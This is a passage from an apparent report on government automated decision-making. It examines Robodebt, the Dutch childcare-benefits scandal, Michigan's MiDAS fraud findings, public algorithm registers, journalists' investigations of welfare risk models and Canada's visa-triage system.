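The software used the simplest kind of rule-based automation and was not the source of the difficulty. The department could have explained the calculation to Lee in one sentence: "We divided A$26,000 by 26 and assumed that you earned A$1,000 in every fortnight." Anyone who had been out of work for half the year could have seen the mistake immediately. In Burrell's terms the obstacle was secrecy, though the department kept the method obscure mainly by leaving it out of letters. Unlike the Spanish ministry with BOSCO, it had never refused to release its code. UTS (2023) notes that without the basis of a debt, people could not judge whether it was wrong or unlawful and had great difficulty challenging it.

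That sentence would have helped some people less than it would have helped Lee. Someone who had worked on and off all year and thrown away her payslips could have followed the division, suspected that it was wrong and still been unable to show what she had earned in a given fortnight. She would probably have paid. She needed to know that the department could not prove a debt with an average, so she did not have to disprove it. This is the fourth kind of opacity, the complexity of the law, which officials made worse by concealing the legal advice. Glenn had an explanation of averaging and access to the department's staff and documents, and he still called the debts accurate.

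Automation's share of the blame is harder to determine. For a year before the online system opened, officers applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 cases, averaging the tax office's figures when people did not respond. The decision to stop asking employers for records therefore came before the online system. Human officers also made some of the worst mistakes in individual cases. One officer decided that Ms H had worked all year, although the correct date was on her file.

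But in that first year the letter asked people to phone, and everyone who responded spoke to an officer who could listen and explain. The online system removed that conversation while the department went from 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission described the automation as an "extremely rigid" system of business rules. The scheme depended on not checking cases, because the department could not have checked hundreds of thousands of them the old way.

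None of the inquiries tested whether people had understood the older, manual debts any better, and Glenn reproduced the online system's letters but not the earlier ones. Because Robodebt became a national scandal, it is also little evidence of how clearly decisions are explained in ordinary automated systems. It does support the argument that errors are easier to correct in bulk when the system is automated. Once the government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could cancel the debts as a group, without waiting for each person to appeal. That would have been much harder if thousands of officers had each made the mistake in a different way.

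### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. On automation, it asked the government to consider creating a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body with the power to audit them. It also recommended that departments that automate decisions say so on their websites, explain the process there in plain language, give people a clear route to a review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.

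Publishing the rules might have exposed averaging sooner, but newspapers were already covering it widely by January 2017, and the scheme lasted almost three more years. Some of the commission's less technical recommendations address those years. It wanted officials to have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations, cabinet to see any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation, and the tribunal to publish its important first-level decisions. It also wanted cabinet documents to stay secret only for a specific public-interest reason.

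The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined six people whom the royal commission had referred to it, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in early 2015. It cleared four of them and found that the other two, both former officials, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled colleagues at Social Services while they were preparing the 2015 cabinet proposal, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither will be prosecuted over these findings, because the evidence included admissions that a criminal court could not use. The anti-corruption commission made no new recommendations, since the government had already changed the budget process and the rules on responding to the Ombudsman.

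Terry Carney, an emeritus law professor and former tribunal member, is less satisfied. He was an early critic of averaging, and a tribunal member relied on one of his articles in ruling against it in 2018. Carney tests the reforms by asking what would happen if a department introduced another flawed system. He asks how citizens would discover it, how they could get a decision reviewed, whether one person's success would lead to a wider correction, and whether the government would necessarily fix a fault once it was exposed. He concludes that individuals again have adequate ways to correct their own cases. He thinks the reforms do much less to prevent harm across a whole system, or to change the political and bureaucratic pressures that produce it. Robodebt fits this distinction, because people who challenged their own debts could win while the department kept sending letters to everyone else.

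Progress on a general law has been slow. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government had accepted the recommendation. This committed the government only to considering such a law. The Attorney-General's Department began a public consultation on a framework in November 2024.

A narrower duty begins on 10 December 2026 under the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024. Federal agencies and most larger companies must then say in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. They must also list the kinds of decisions involved and the kinds of personal information the programs use. The duty also applies where a program only does something substantially and directly related to a decision that a person makes, so it still applies when an official signs off on the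 decision.

If the duty had existed in 2016, Lee could have learned from the department's privacy policy that a program used tax records to raise debts. The duty would not have required the policy to mention averaging, or the department to tell Lee that the program had raised this particular debt.

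## Inquiries into Dutch childcare benefits and Michigan unemployment claims

In the 2010s, authorities in the Netherlands and the American state of Michigan each accused tens of thousands of people of cheating on benefits, mostly without good grounds. Both used software, as Australia did for Robodebt. The Dutch tax authority used a risk score to choose which claims its officials would check, while Michigan's unemployment agency let a program decide on its own that someone had committed fraud.

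### A year's allowance for one missing signature

Dutch parents can claim an allowance towards the cost of childcare and pay the rest, the "personal contribution", themselves. The tax authority pays the allowance in advance, and in the early years it could check claims only afterwards, sometimes up to five years later. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, describes how officials reclaimed the allowance for the whole year if a parent had not paid all of her contribution or a signature was missing, although she had already spent the money on childcare.

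Suppose childcare costs €11,000 a year, the state pays €10,000, and a parent pays only €900 of her €1,000 contribution. Under the "all or nothing" rule, she had to repay the full €10,000. If the authority had based her allowance on the costs she actually paid, as the government decided in late 2019 that it should, she would have had to repay about €90. Parents with the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they faced the largest repayment demands.

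The law did not require this. In 2009 the authority consulted the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, who replied that it could reduce the allowance case by case and that the strict reading was only "arguable". The authority chose the strict reading, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted it until October 2019. Parents could not have found this rule even by reading the legislation carefully, yet it ruined some of them.

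In 2013, after a gang had used false addresses to claim other Dutch benefits, the authority set up a team to pursue organised fraud. When the team suspected a childcare organisation, officials stopped the allowances of all its customers before looking at any of them individually. In one case, CAF 11, investigators found no evidence of fraud at the organisation, but officials kept treating the parents as potential fraudsters. The inquiry found that decisions were unclear and that the authority handled objections slowly and without enough independence from the officials who had made the decisions.

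### Fraud labels and blacked-out documents

A parent unable to repay could ask for a repayment plan based on what she could afford. The authority refused if it thought her debt was probably due to "malice or gross negligence". She then had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, about €417 a month on a debt of €10,000, and could lose her car or home if she fell behind.

Between 2012 and 2019 the authority put this label on 25,000 to 35,000 people. A later check of a random sample found that 94% of the labels were unjustified by the standards of 2020, because officials had not properly recorded a reason, had no clear evidence, or had not told the parent the grounds. A memo from February 2016 proposed labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000, without any check, to clear 7,000 requests for payment plans quickly. The inquiry could not establish what happened to the proposal.

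The tax authority also kept a list of suspected fraudsters that included people other than parents. According to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*, investigators from the Dutch data protection authority found that an anonymous tip, perhaps from an angry neighbour, could be enough to put someone on the list and that nobody could get off it. Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) puts the number of people listed at 270,000. VATupdate's *Tax authorities sends a letter about fraud detection* (2021) reported that the tax authority planned to send letters in the first half of 2021 telling about 240,000 people that they were listed, which they could hardly have challenged until then.

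Going to court did not guarantee that a parent would see the full record. The inquiry found that officials had compiled court files and answered freedom of information requests with a particular legal or political result in mind, so information came late, in part or not at all. Officials could withhold documents or black out passages to protect their colleagues' or their own "personal policy views". The committee accepted that this could be legitimate but thought officials regularly used this exception too broadly. The Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter to parliament, reports that the ministry had since removed these redactions from nearly all its earlier releases about childcare allowance.

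### A risk score that caseworkers could not see

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the tax authority's risk model for childcare benefit claims. Its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, and the ministry's letter explain how the model worked. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority ran new and amended claims through the model each month before paying them. Staff had trained it on thousands of past claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect.

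Training produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, such as income, debts and the distance between home and nursery. Each claim received a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Officials checked the highest-scoring claims by hand. The number they checked depended on how many staff were free that month, so a claim that went unchecked in a busy month might have been checked in a quiet one.

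These officials saw neither the score nor the indicators behind it. They compared the claim with the legal conditions and asked for documents if something looked wrong. A parent who asked why her payment was late could not get the real answer from the person handling her file. The wait could last several months, and if the tax authority lost her documents, it could wrongly cut her allowance. The tax authority had introduced the model partly to catch errors early and prevent large repayments, but under the all-or-nothing rule, a check that found a small error could lead to a large repayment.

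One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having it raised the score, but not enough to produce a high score without other indicators. The data protection authority ruled that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax authority had already dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors. The 1,000 highest-scoring claims came disproportionately from people without Dutch nationality, single parents and families with incomes below €20,000.

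The model learned from data, but its scorecard was a list of indicators and points that officials could have read. The tax authority could presumably have shown each caseworker which indicators had raised a claim's score. Its next design, tried on 500 rent allowance claims in 2021, used fixed signals, such as a rent that changed three times in quick succession. Officials were supposed to know why the system had selected a claim and tell the claimant. Under the older model, even an honest explanation would have had the same limits as an explanation of Joan's risk score.

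### How Michigan turned wage records into fraud

Between October 2013 and August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) identified suspected fraud in unemployment claims and imposed penalties, often without any official taking part.

Many of the accusations rested on averaged wages, as the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) explains. Employers reported each worker's pay for the quarter, and the agency spread it evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt spread pay over fortnights. Someone who lost her job halfway through a quarter would therefore seem to have been working while she claimed benefits. In Michigan this mistake led to findings of fraud as well as false debts like those in Australia.

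The agency did give people a chance to respond, but many probably never knew. The Michigan AFL-CIO, the state's union federation, reports in *Auditor General Hits Snyder on Screw-Ups in UI “Robofraud” & Veterans Home* that the program sent messages to online accounts that were hard to find, often six months or more after people had gone back to work. If they did not reply, the program found them guilty of fraud and added a 400% penalty plus 12% interest. A $1,000 overpayment would become a $5,000 bill before interest. Most people found out only when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

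State auditors told the agency to explain its accusations better and gather more information before deciding, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported. Fraud depends on intent, and when someone had not replied, the program had little evidence of intent beyond the mismatch in the records. An accurate explanation might have read, "We averaged your wages over the quarter, they overlapped with your benefits, and you did not answer our message," and almost anyone who received it could have seen how weak the case was.

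### How many of the findings were wrong

After Congressman Sander Levin and others complained, Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined the fraud findings that people had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
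|---|---|---|
| The program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups together | 62,784 | About 70% |

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) gives a higher figure, 93%, from an earlier review of only some of the cases. The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators caught some bad accusations, but it doesn't measure how much they helped, because the cases that reached them may have been stronger to begin with. Human involvement was not enough to prevent bad accusations, since 44% of investigators' findings also failed.

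A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to commit fraud, though it has an obvious interest in describing its mistakes this way. Where the agency had averaged wages, it reversed the finding unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often reluctant to do. The 85% is therefore the share of accusations that the agency could not support, and some of those may have been true.

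Appeals had settled only 4,955 further cases, about 7% of the total, so the agency would have missed nearly all of its mistakes if it had relied on appeals to find them.

The main lawsuit, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, began in 2015 and ended with a $20 million settlement, to which a judge gave final approval in January 2024. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the settlement covered about 3,000 people and repaid them more than the state had wrongly claimed. The agency estimated that it had wrongly accused about 40,000 people, but the settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to be heard (Michigan Public, *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement*, 2023). Someone who had fought a false accusation for two years but paid nothing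 would not have qualified.

### What the software hid, and what people hid

Much of what the Dutch parents and Michigan claimants could not find out had little to do with software.

| What a person could not find out | Why | Could clerks with paper files have hidden it? |
|---|---|---|
| Why the Dutch authority checked her claim | Even the caseworker could not see the score or indicators | A clerk might have hidden his reason, but he would have known it |
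| Why one error cost a year's allowance | The authority had chosen a rule that the law did not require | Yes |
| Why she could not have a payment plan | Officials recorded no proper reason or did not give it to her | Yes |
| That she was on a list of suspected fraudsters | Nobody told her | Yes, though probably for fewer people |
| That Michigan suspected her of fraud | The message went to an online account she no longer used | Yes, by writing to an old address |
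| Why Michigan thought she had intended fraud | A program had treated a mismatch and silence as enough | Partly, since staff also relied on averaged wages |

In Michigan, both staff and the program used averaged wages. By May 2017 the agency had reversed 6,872 findings in which staff had taken part, and 72% of those had relied on averaging. The program applied this bad method to more people than staff could have handled.

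In the Netherlands, the harm seems to have depended more on the repayment rule than on how the authority selected claims. The authority used the same kind of model for rent allowance but applied the label of malice or gross negligence mostly to parents who owed childcare allowance, because those debts were larger. This comparison is only suggestive, because the inquiry studied rent allowance in less detail.

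The effects of the software are harder to separate from those of the staff cuts. The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) ("Blind to people and the law"), the report of a second parliamentary inquiry, concluded that cuts had made services worse. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), the cuts and digitisation both reduced access to help for people who struggled with forms. The government had expected greater efficiency to make up for many of the cuts at the tax authority, so digitisation and the cuts were part of the same plan.

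The wish to process claims in bulk also contributed to the law's harshness. In 2004, nine years before the risk model, the Council of State's advisers recommended a hardship clause that would have let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused because, in effect, it wanted the authority to apply the rules mechanically, and exceptions would have interfered with that. Automation could therefore deprive a citizen of the chance of individual treatment even if no program decided her case.

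### What inquiries can and cannot show

An inquiry can get answers that an authority would not give voluntarily. In July 2017 the tax authority told the data protection regulator that it did not use nationality to select claims for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits department admitted that the July 2017 answers had been wrong or incomplete. The regulator obtained the scorecards only after visiting the offices and demanding documents. By then an employee had deleted the results of searches by nationality, citing data protection rules, and one result survived only because a member of staff found it in his own files. The regulator's chairman said that the tax authority had misled investigators several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*.

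The 2020 committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath. In a March 2017 memo, an official had recommended compensating the CAF 11 parents, but the government at first gave parliament the memo without its most important parts. It released the whole memo only after someone read out the legal advice at a public hearing. The committee found that it too received information slowly and sometimes incompletely.

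An inquiry's findings also depend on its terms of reference. The 2020 inquiry was not asked to examine risk profiles or blacklists, so its report is mostly about ministers, officials and courts. The regulator's report is mostly about data because the regulator examined only the use of nationality. Someone who read only one of these reports could easily misjudge how much the software mattered. In Michigan, much of the evidence comes from the agency's review of itself, which covered far more cases than the Dutch sample but was less independent.

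The more serious limitation is that governments hold inquiries like these only after something has gone badly wrong. If 200 authorities used software to check benefit claims and three caused a scandal, inquiries into those three might find harsh penalties, confusing letters and too few staff each time. If half of the other 197 had the same problems, those problems would not explain much about why the three failed, but nobody would know this without investigating the others. The three inquiries also would not show how many of the 197 had treated people well.

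This bias does not necessarily make automation look worse than it is. A scandal usually needs large losses, many victims, and persistent journalists or politicians, so a program that wrongly takes €5 a month from each of 50,000 people might never attract an inquiry. The 85% and 94% error rates from Michigan and the Netherlands are therefore not estimates for automated systems in general, and rates elsewhere could be far lower. The 2024 committee warned that a similar scandal "could happen again tomorrow" because the underlying patterns remained. After 40 hearings, its members were well placed to judge the danger in the Netherlands, but they had not measured how often such failures occur.

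The victims of a scandal can be hard to count even after several official bodies have studied it. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays a report in the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not really victims. NRC's sources were seven people closely involved and internal emails and memos. If the report is right, the number of parents compensated is considerably higher than the number the tax authority wronged.

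## Public registers, impact assessments and investigations by outsiders

Inquiries mostly follow disasters, so they reveal little about how ordinary systems treat people. An *algorithm register*, a public list in which authorities describe the automated systems they use, could help. If a register were complete, researchers could study a random sample of its systems, and a claimant could look up the software behind a letter she received. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), only 18% of countries require governments to disclose their AI systems. Britain and the Netherlands have national registers.

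### What an entry contains

The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in 2021 and later made it mandatory for central departments. According to Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, each record has a plain-language summary for the public and a more detailed tier for experts. Computer Weekly's *Latest list of AI in government decision-making published* says the records cover the data, the technology, how risks are handled and what role staff play. The official *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* defines a tool as something that uses "complex algorithms", which it calls a deliberately broad term, but a program that only averages four payslips might still fall outside it.

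An entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register has four sections: general information, responsible use, functioning and metadata. The authority describes the data and the technical workings in its own words and states whether the system learns by itself. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, note that the register has no separate field for training data, so a reader may not learn which past cases a risk score is based on. Authorities can also leave fields empty. For example, one entry lists software that checks residents' online applications to their municipality as "impactful", but the field for its impact assessment reads "Field not filled in". The software was still in development.

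Even a perfect register entry is a system-level explanation. Joan could learn from it that the authority used software and what rule the software applied, but not which of her payslips the authority used.

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) closely examines the register entry for Avola, a rule-based program that advises caseworkers in a Dutch city on who qualifies for welfare. The entry lists the datasets, the articles of law, the complaints procedure and the caseworker's right to decide. Its only information on risk is that the city carried out a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment. Ombudsman and civil society staff who studied the entry could not tell who had taken part in the assessments, what the assessments had found, or whether they applied to the current version of the software. One of the ombudsman's researchers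 said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

The city let the researchers read the rights assessment. In answer to a question about how the city measured Avola's errors, officials had written that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached". A resident who obtained this document through a freedom-of-information request would have learned that nobody was counting the mistakes, but would have had no figures to use in court.

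### How many systems the registers cover

By 5 June 2026, 513 Dutch organisations had joined the register and published a total of 1,450 descriptions, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Of these descriptions, 41 were for high-risk AI systems and 653 for other "impactful" algorithms. Amsterdam had published 69, while Maastricht, Zwolle and Dordrecht had joined but published none.

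It is hard to say what share of the systems in use this represents. The best evidence is from 2024, when the Dutch national audit office asked 70 central government organisations what AI they had. They reported 433 systems, of which 22, or 5%, were in the register (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, 2024). Only 120 of the 433 were in use, and not all of them had to be registered, so the 5% understates coverage. But even if all 22 registered systems were in use, they made up only 18% of the 120. The register has grown a great deal since then, but the auditors relied on what organisations told them and left out municipalities and software that only applies written rules.

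Britain had published 125 records by April 2026. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI site, reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published a record for every tool covered by the rules that they had identified by March 2025. That list leaves out the public bodies attached to the departments, and because the departments drew it up themselves, outsiders cannot tell which tools they missed.

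In September 2025 the Dutch government decided not to require registration by law for now, but it asked its own auditors to check how complete and accurate the entries were (Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025)). The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but Peljto and colleagues note that systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section the public cannot see.

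### Whether affected people use them

In July 2023 the Dutch minister told parliament that about 400 people a week visited the national algorithm register (Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66) en Azarkan (DENK)* (2023)). The register held only 123 algorithms then, so it may have more visitors now. The minister did not say who the visitors were, but some were presumably civil servants, researchers and journalists.

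An official user study from the same year, ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023), is more informative about the obstacles. Just over half of the 50 people interviewed thought the site worked well, but many could not find the full list of algorithms without the interviewer's help. A search for the Dutch word for "parking" returned no results, although a search for a shorter form of the word returned some. The study also noted that people with a problem usually know which organisation they are dealing with but not what its algorithm is called. Only four of the 43 interviews were with ordinary citizens.

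The simplest remedy would be to mention the register in decision letters. Dutch senators asked in 2025 how citizens were supposed to find the register, and pointed to France, where by their account a decision is invalid if the authority fails to disclose that it used an algorithm. The minister replied that talks about informing citizens were under way and that letters could perhaps refer to the register (Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025)). Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI since February 2025, but researchers found that many were hard to find or contained little information (ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026)).

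### What outsiders obtained

Journalists and campaigners have learned much more about a few systems by obtaining material that registers do not contain.

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients and decide whom to investigate. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports and WIRED requested the model under freedom-of-information law, and the city eventually handed it over. They also obtained its training data. The model combined 315 facts about each person in 500 decision trees, so nobody could have worked out the reasons for a score by reading the model. But the reporters could change one fact in an invented person's file and run the model again, which is the test that Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind. In 2023, the reporters wrote that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score. They also found that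 the model used only the existence of some of the caseworkers' written comments, not their content, so praise for a claimant's efforts counted the same as a complaint about them.

The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the source code of two old versions of the score that the national family-benefits fund uses to choose households for checks. The code, which the group published in 2023, used logistic regression, the method behind Joan's risk score. Low income, unemployment and receipt of the minimum-income benefit all raised a household's score. Almost anyone could follow these weights once they saw them, so secrecy had kept families from understanding the score. The fund refused to release the version then in use because, it said, doing so would help people cheat. Rotterdam had also stopped using its model before the public saw how it worked, so in both cases people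 learned only how they had been scored in the past.

Sweden's social insurance agency would not disclose how its model selected parents for investigation when they claimed benefit for staying at home with a sick child. Svenska Dagbladet and Lighthouse Reports instead obtained figures from the inspectorate that supervises the agency, with results for thousands of parents the model had selected and a random sample for comparison. In 2024 the reporters found that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree. Outcome data can therefore reveal a pattern even if the model stays secret, but an individual parent cannot learn from it why the agency selected her.

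The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend people for officials to act against. In 2024 the campaign group Privacy International published manuals and assessments that it had obtained after a long freedom-of-information dispute. According to these documents, officials had to give a written reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. The Home Office said that a person reviewed every recommendation, but the design made it easier to agree with the software, and the people affected did not know that it had been used. A register entry that says "a human makes the final decision" would be accurate but would omit that officials had to explain only their rejections.

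These requests take persistence. The Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom (2025) asked the country's ten largest municipalities for the impact assessments of their algorithms, and eight missed the legal deadline for a decision. We also learn little about typical systems from the investigations, because reporters choose targets where they suspect harm.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to be open about how it built Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications to investigate for possible fraud. The city chose a type of model that let officials see how much each of 15 facts contributed to the score, and it left out nationality and gender. It paid for outside reviews and consulted the Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the project, but the city went ahead.

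Tests showed that the first version of the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. To correct this, the developers gave some past cases more weight in training. In 2023 Amsterdam tried the new version on about 1,600 real applications. It wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city dropped it. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw could reconstruct all this in 2025 because the city gave them access to the models and the results.

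The city's openness made it possible to establish within months that the model had failed, whereas Rotterdam used its model for about four years. It also gave other cities a documented warning that a readable model can still be unfair. It did less for the welfare recipients who had said at the start that they did not want such a system, because the city stopped only when its own measurements gave poor results.

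### The legibility trap

This is close to what Pandey and Saxena call the "legibility trap". They argue that the way agencies keep records filters out objections such as "do not build this". An agency can answer only for what it has recorded, and it fixes the categories for recording public input before anyone speaks. Better record-keeping does not help, because it sorts the same input into finer categories.

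In Allegheny County, an official document on the child welfare score describes community engagement as a priority and counts six meetings. Another shows that the "community" included county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. None of the documents mentions participation by families whom the county scored. In Detroit, the organiser Tawana Petty told the city council in 2020 that the police were using racially biased facial recognition on Black residents while mainly white cities were banning it. The council renewed the contract. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council had treated a charge of racial injustice as one preference to weigh against those of crime victims.

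Oakland did better because its law gave the public's representatives some power. The city council cannot approve surveillance technology until it has considered advice from an independent privacy commission and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the commission had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff, and a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents from it.

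The argument is a good explanation of why a consultation can be thoroughly documented and change nothing, but it is less convincing as a general law. It rests on only three cases, and documents cannot show how officials reached a decision. The record could look much the same whether a council ignored Petty or thought hard about her argument and rejected it. Losing a vote is also different from being filtered out. Pandey and Saxena say that one case of well-designed participation producing real accountability, without outside legal authority, would refute them. Amsterdam does not qualify, because the recipients' objection did not decide the outcome.

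Registers seem open to the same criticism, although the paper does not discuss them. The Avola entry records that the city completed two assessments, which an auditor can tick off on a checklist, but the admission that nobody counted errors stayed in the file.

### Who reads on the citizen's behalf

Defenders of registers can reply that although most citizens won't read registers, they benefit from what journalists, ombudsmen and courts find in them. De Troya and colleagues recommend designing registers for such intermediaries. According to Peljto and colleagues, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) makes the same recommendation in *Algorithm Registers*. The Dutch government says its register increasingly serves authorities, supervisors and researchers.

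The investigations support the argument about intermediaries. A single welfare recipient in Rotterdam could not have tested the model, and did not need to after reporters had tested it. The investigations give less support to registers in their present form, because the decisive evidence was a model file, old source code, outcome figures and internal manuals. Nieuwenhuizen found that Dutch supervisors and watchdogs considered the published information of limited use, and that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. For now, a register mainly helps journalists by showing that a system exists, so they know what to request. Full impact assessments, which Canada publishes for federal systems such as its visa software, would help them more, as would error rates and results for different groups.

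Nieuwenhuizen also found that filling in a register entry makes officials ask whether a system is justified, what its legal basis is and how they manage its risks. This could improve decisions even for claimants who never consult the register.

Register entries, impact assessments and source code could not show that claimants understand decisions any better. De Troya and colleagues spoke to eight people, none of them a benefit claimant. Visitor counts show that someone opened a page, and source code shows what a program does with a file. If two people refused by the same registered system received identical letters, one might spot a wrong figure while the other gave up after the first paragraph. The register entry, impact assessment and code would not record that difference.

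## What applicants and the public say they understand

Few researchers have asked people what they understood of a decision that software helped to make, and fewer have checked whether they were right. The evidence mostly comes from online discussions, a few interviews and opinion surveys. The most detailed study is about Canadian visitor visas. Canada's immigration department has published more about its software than most authorities have, but applicants still guess among themselves about why officers refused them.

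### How Canada sorts visa applications

In 2018 Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal immigration department, began using two models to sort online visitor-visa applications from China and India. IRCC updated both models in January 2022 and added a third for all other countries, according to its *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister.

An officer must decide whether the applicant is eligible, for instance whether she is likely to go home at the end of her visit, and whether she is admissible, which includes security and criminal checks. The models sort applications by complexity and can approve eligibility for routine ones, such as those from certain people Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years. An officer then checks admissibility and makes the final decision. Officers fully assess the other applications. The models cannot refuse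 anyone or recommend a refusal. According to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), the system makes eligibility checks on routine applications 87% faster, and officers fully review a sample of the applications it selects for approval.

The models are decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions. One might be whether the applicant has held a Canadian visa before. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the method and suggested trying more complex kinds of model. IRCC kept the decision trees, partly because they are easier to explain.

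Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared this review and IRCC's impact assessment, which Canada's directive on automated decisions requires, with what applicants wrote on Reddit. Only nine of the assessment's 65 questions about risk ask for a long written answer. Officials described bias tests, audit trails and logs of when staff override the system, and repeatedly noted that many of these materials are not public. They rated the system's overall impact as moderate, the second of four levels, and its impact on rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", because it only sorts applications and approves some of them. A diligent applicant could learn from these documents that IRCC uses a decision tree, but little about the tree's questions or what makes a file complex.

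The Council's review is also old. It dates from 2018, before the directive took effect, and does not cover everything the directive requires, according to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page. At that time the models handled only applications from China and India, and refusals made up a fairly small share of the cases the reviewers considered. In 2024 the department refused 54% of visitor-visa applications, according to Toronto Star figures cited by Singh in Business Standard. The reviewers endorsed retraining the models every three months, so the models themselves may have kept up with this change.

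### What applicants wrote

Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration, written between June 2021 and September 2025. They used a program to group the posts by topic, then read and interpreted the groups themselves. The detailed findings come from only three of the 42 groups, those specifically about visitor visas, which held about 5% of the posts, or roughly 160. The other groups dealt with other routes, such as permanent residence, or with steps common to many kinds of application.

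One of the three groups was about refusals. A user described a friend who had applied for a transit visa to change planes in Canada, with a layover of about four hours. The friend had reported C$1,500 for the stay. The refusal letter cited the regulation that visitors must leave when their stay ends, and gave as the reason that his "assets and financial situation are insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". The user asked whether C$1,500 was too little, and added that the friend had more money for the whole trip but thought the form asked only about the transit.

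The friend knew that the department had refused him, which rule it had applied and what kind of fact had counted against him. He did not know what the officer had compared the C$1,500 with, or whether the rest of his travel money would have helped. In such cases other users offer advice based on their own applications, such as proving that you own property, getting a letter from your employer approving your leave, and not hinting that you might want to immigrate. Posters often tried to work out how much money was enough. There may be no such figure, because an officer judges each case on several facts together. The officer might therefore have had no threshold to give him, but could have explained why C$1,500 was too little for four hours.

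People who were waiting also compared processing times. One wrote that the official time had risen from around 210 days to over 390. Another supposed that the official figure was an average and that their own wait should be about half as long, and a third had just heard back after 270 days. A pregnant woman whose parents had been refused once was trying to decide whether they should apply for a different visa before her November due date or wait until the following year. She feared that another refusal would hurt their chances later.

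The third group of posts was about when and how to apply. An Afghan living in Kuwait asked whether to apply alone or with the family, and how much money to show. Others wondered whether nationality or an American visa made a difference.

Das and colleagues did not check which of these guesses were right, but a few seem partly right. Travel history matters in at least one way, since IRCC treats some people with earlier approvals as routine, and IRCC does use separate models for Chinese and Indian applicants. The suspicion about nationality is harder to settle. IRCC told reporters that its officers assess every application fairly, whatever the applicant's country of origin. But New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that a parliamentary committee investigated study permits in 2022, after approval rates for French-speaking Africans had fallen as low as 27%,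 and concluded that racial bias was a factor. No comparable independent review has examined whether the newer triage system produces uneven results.

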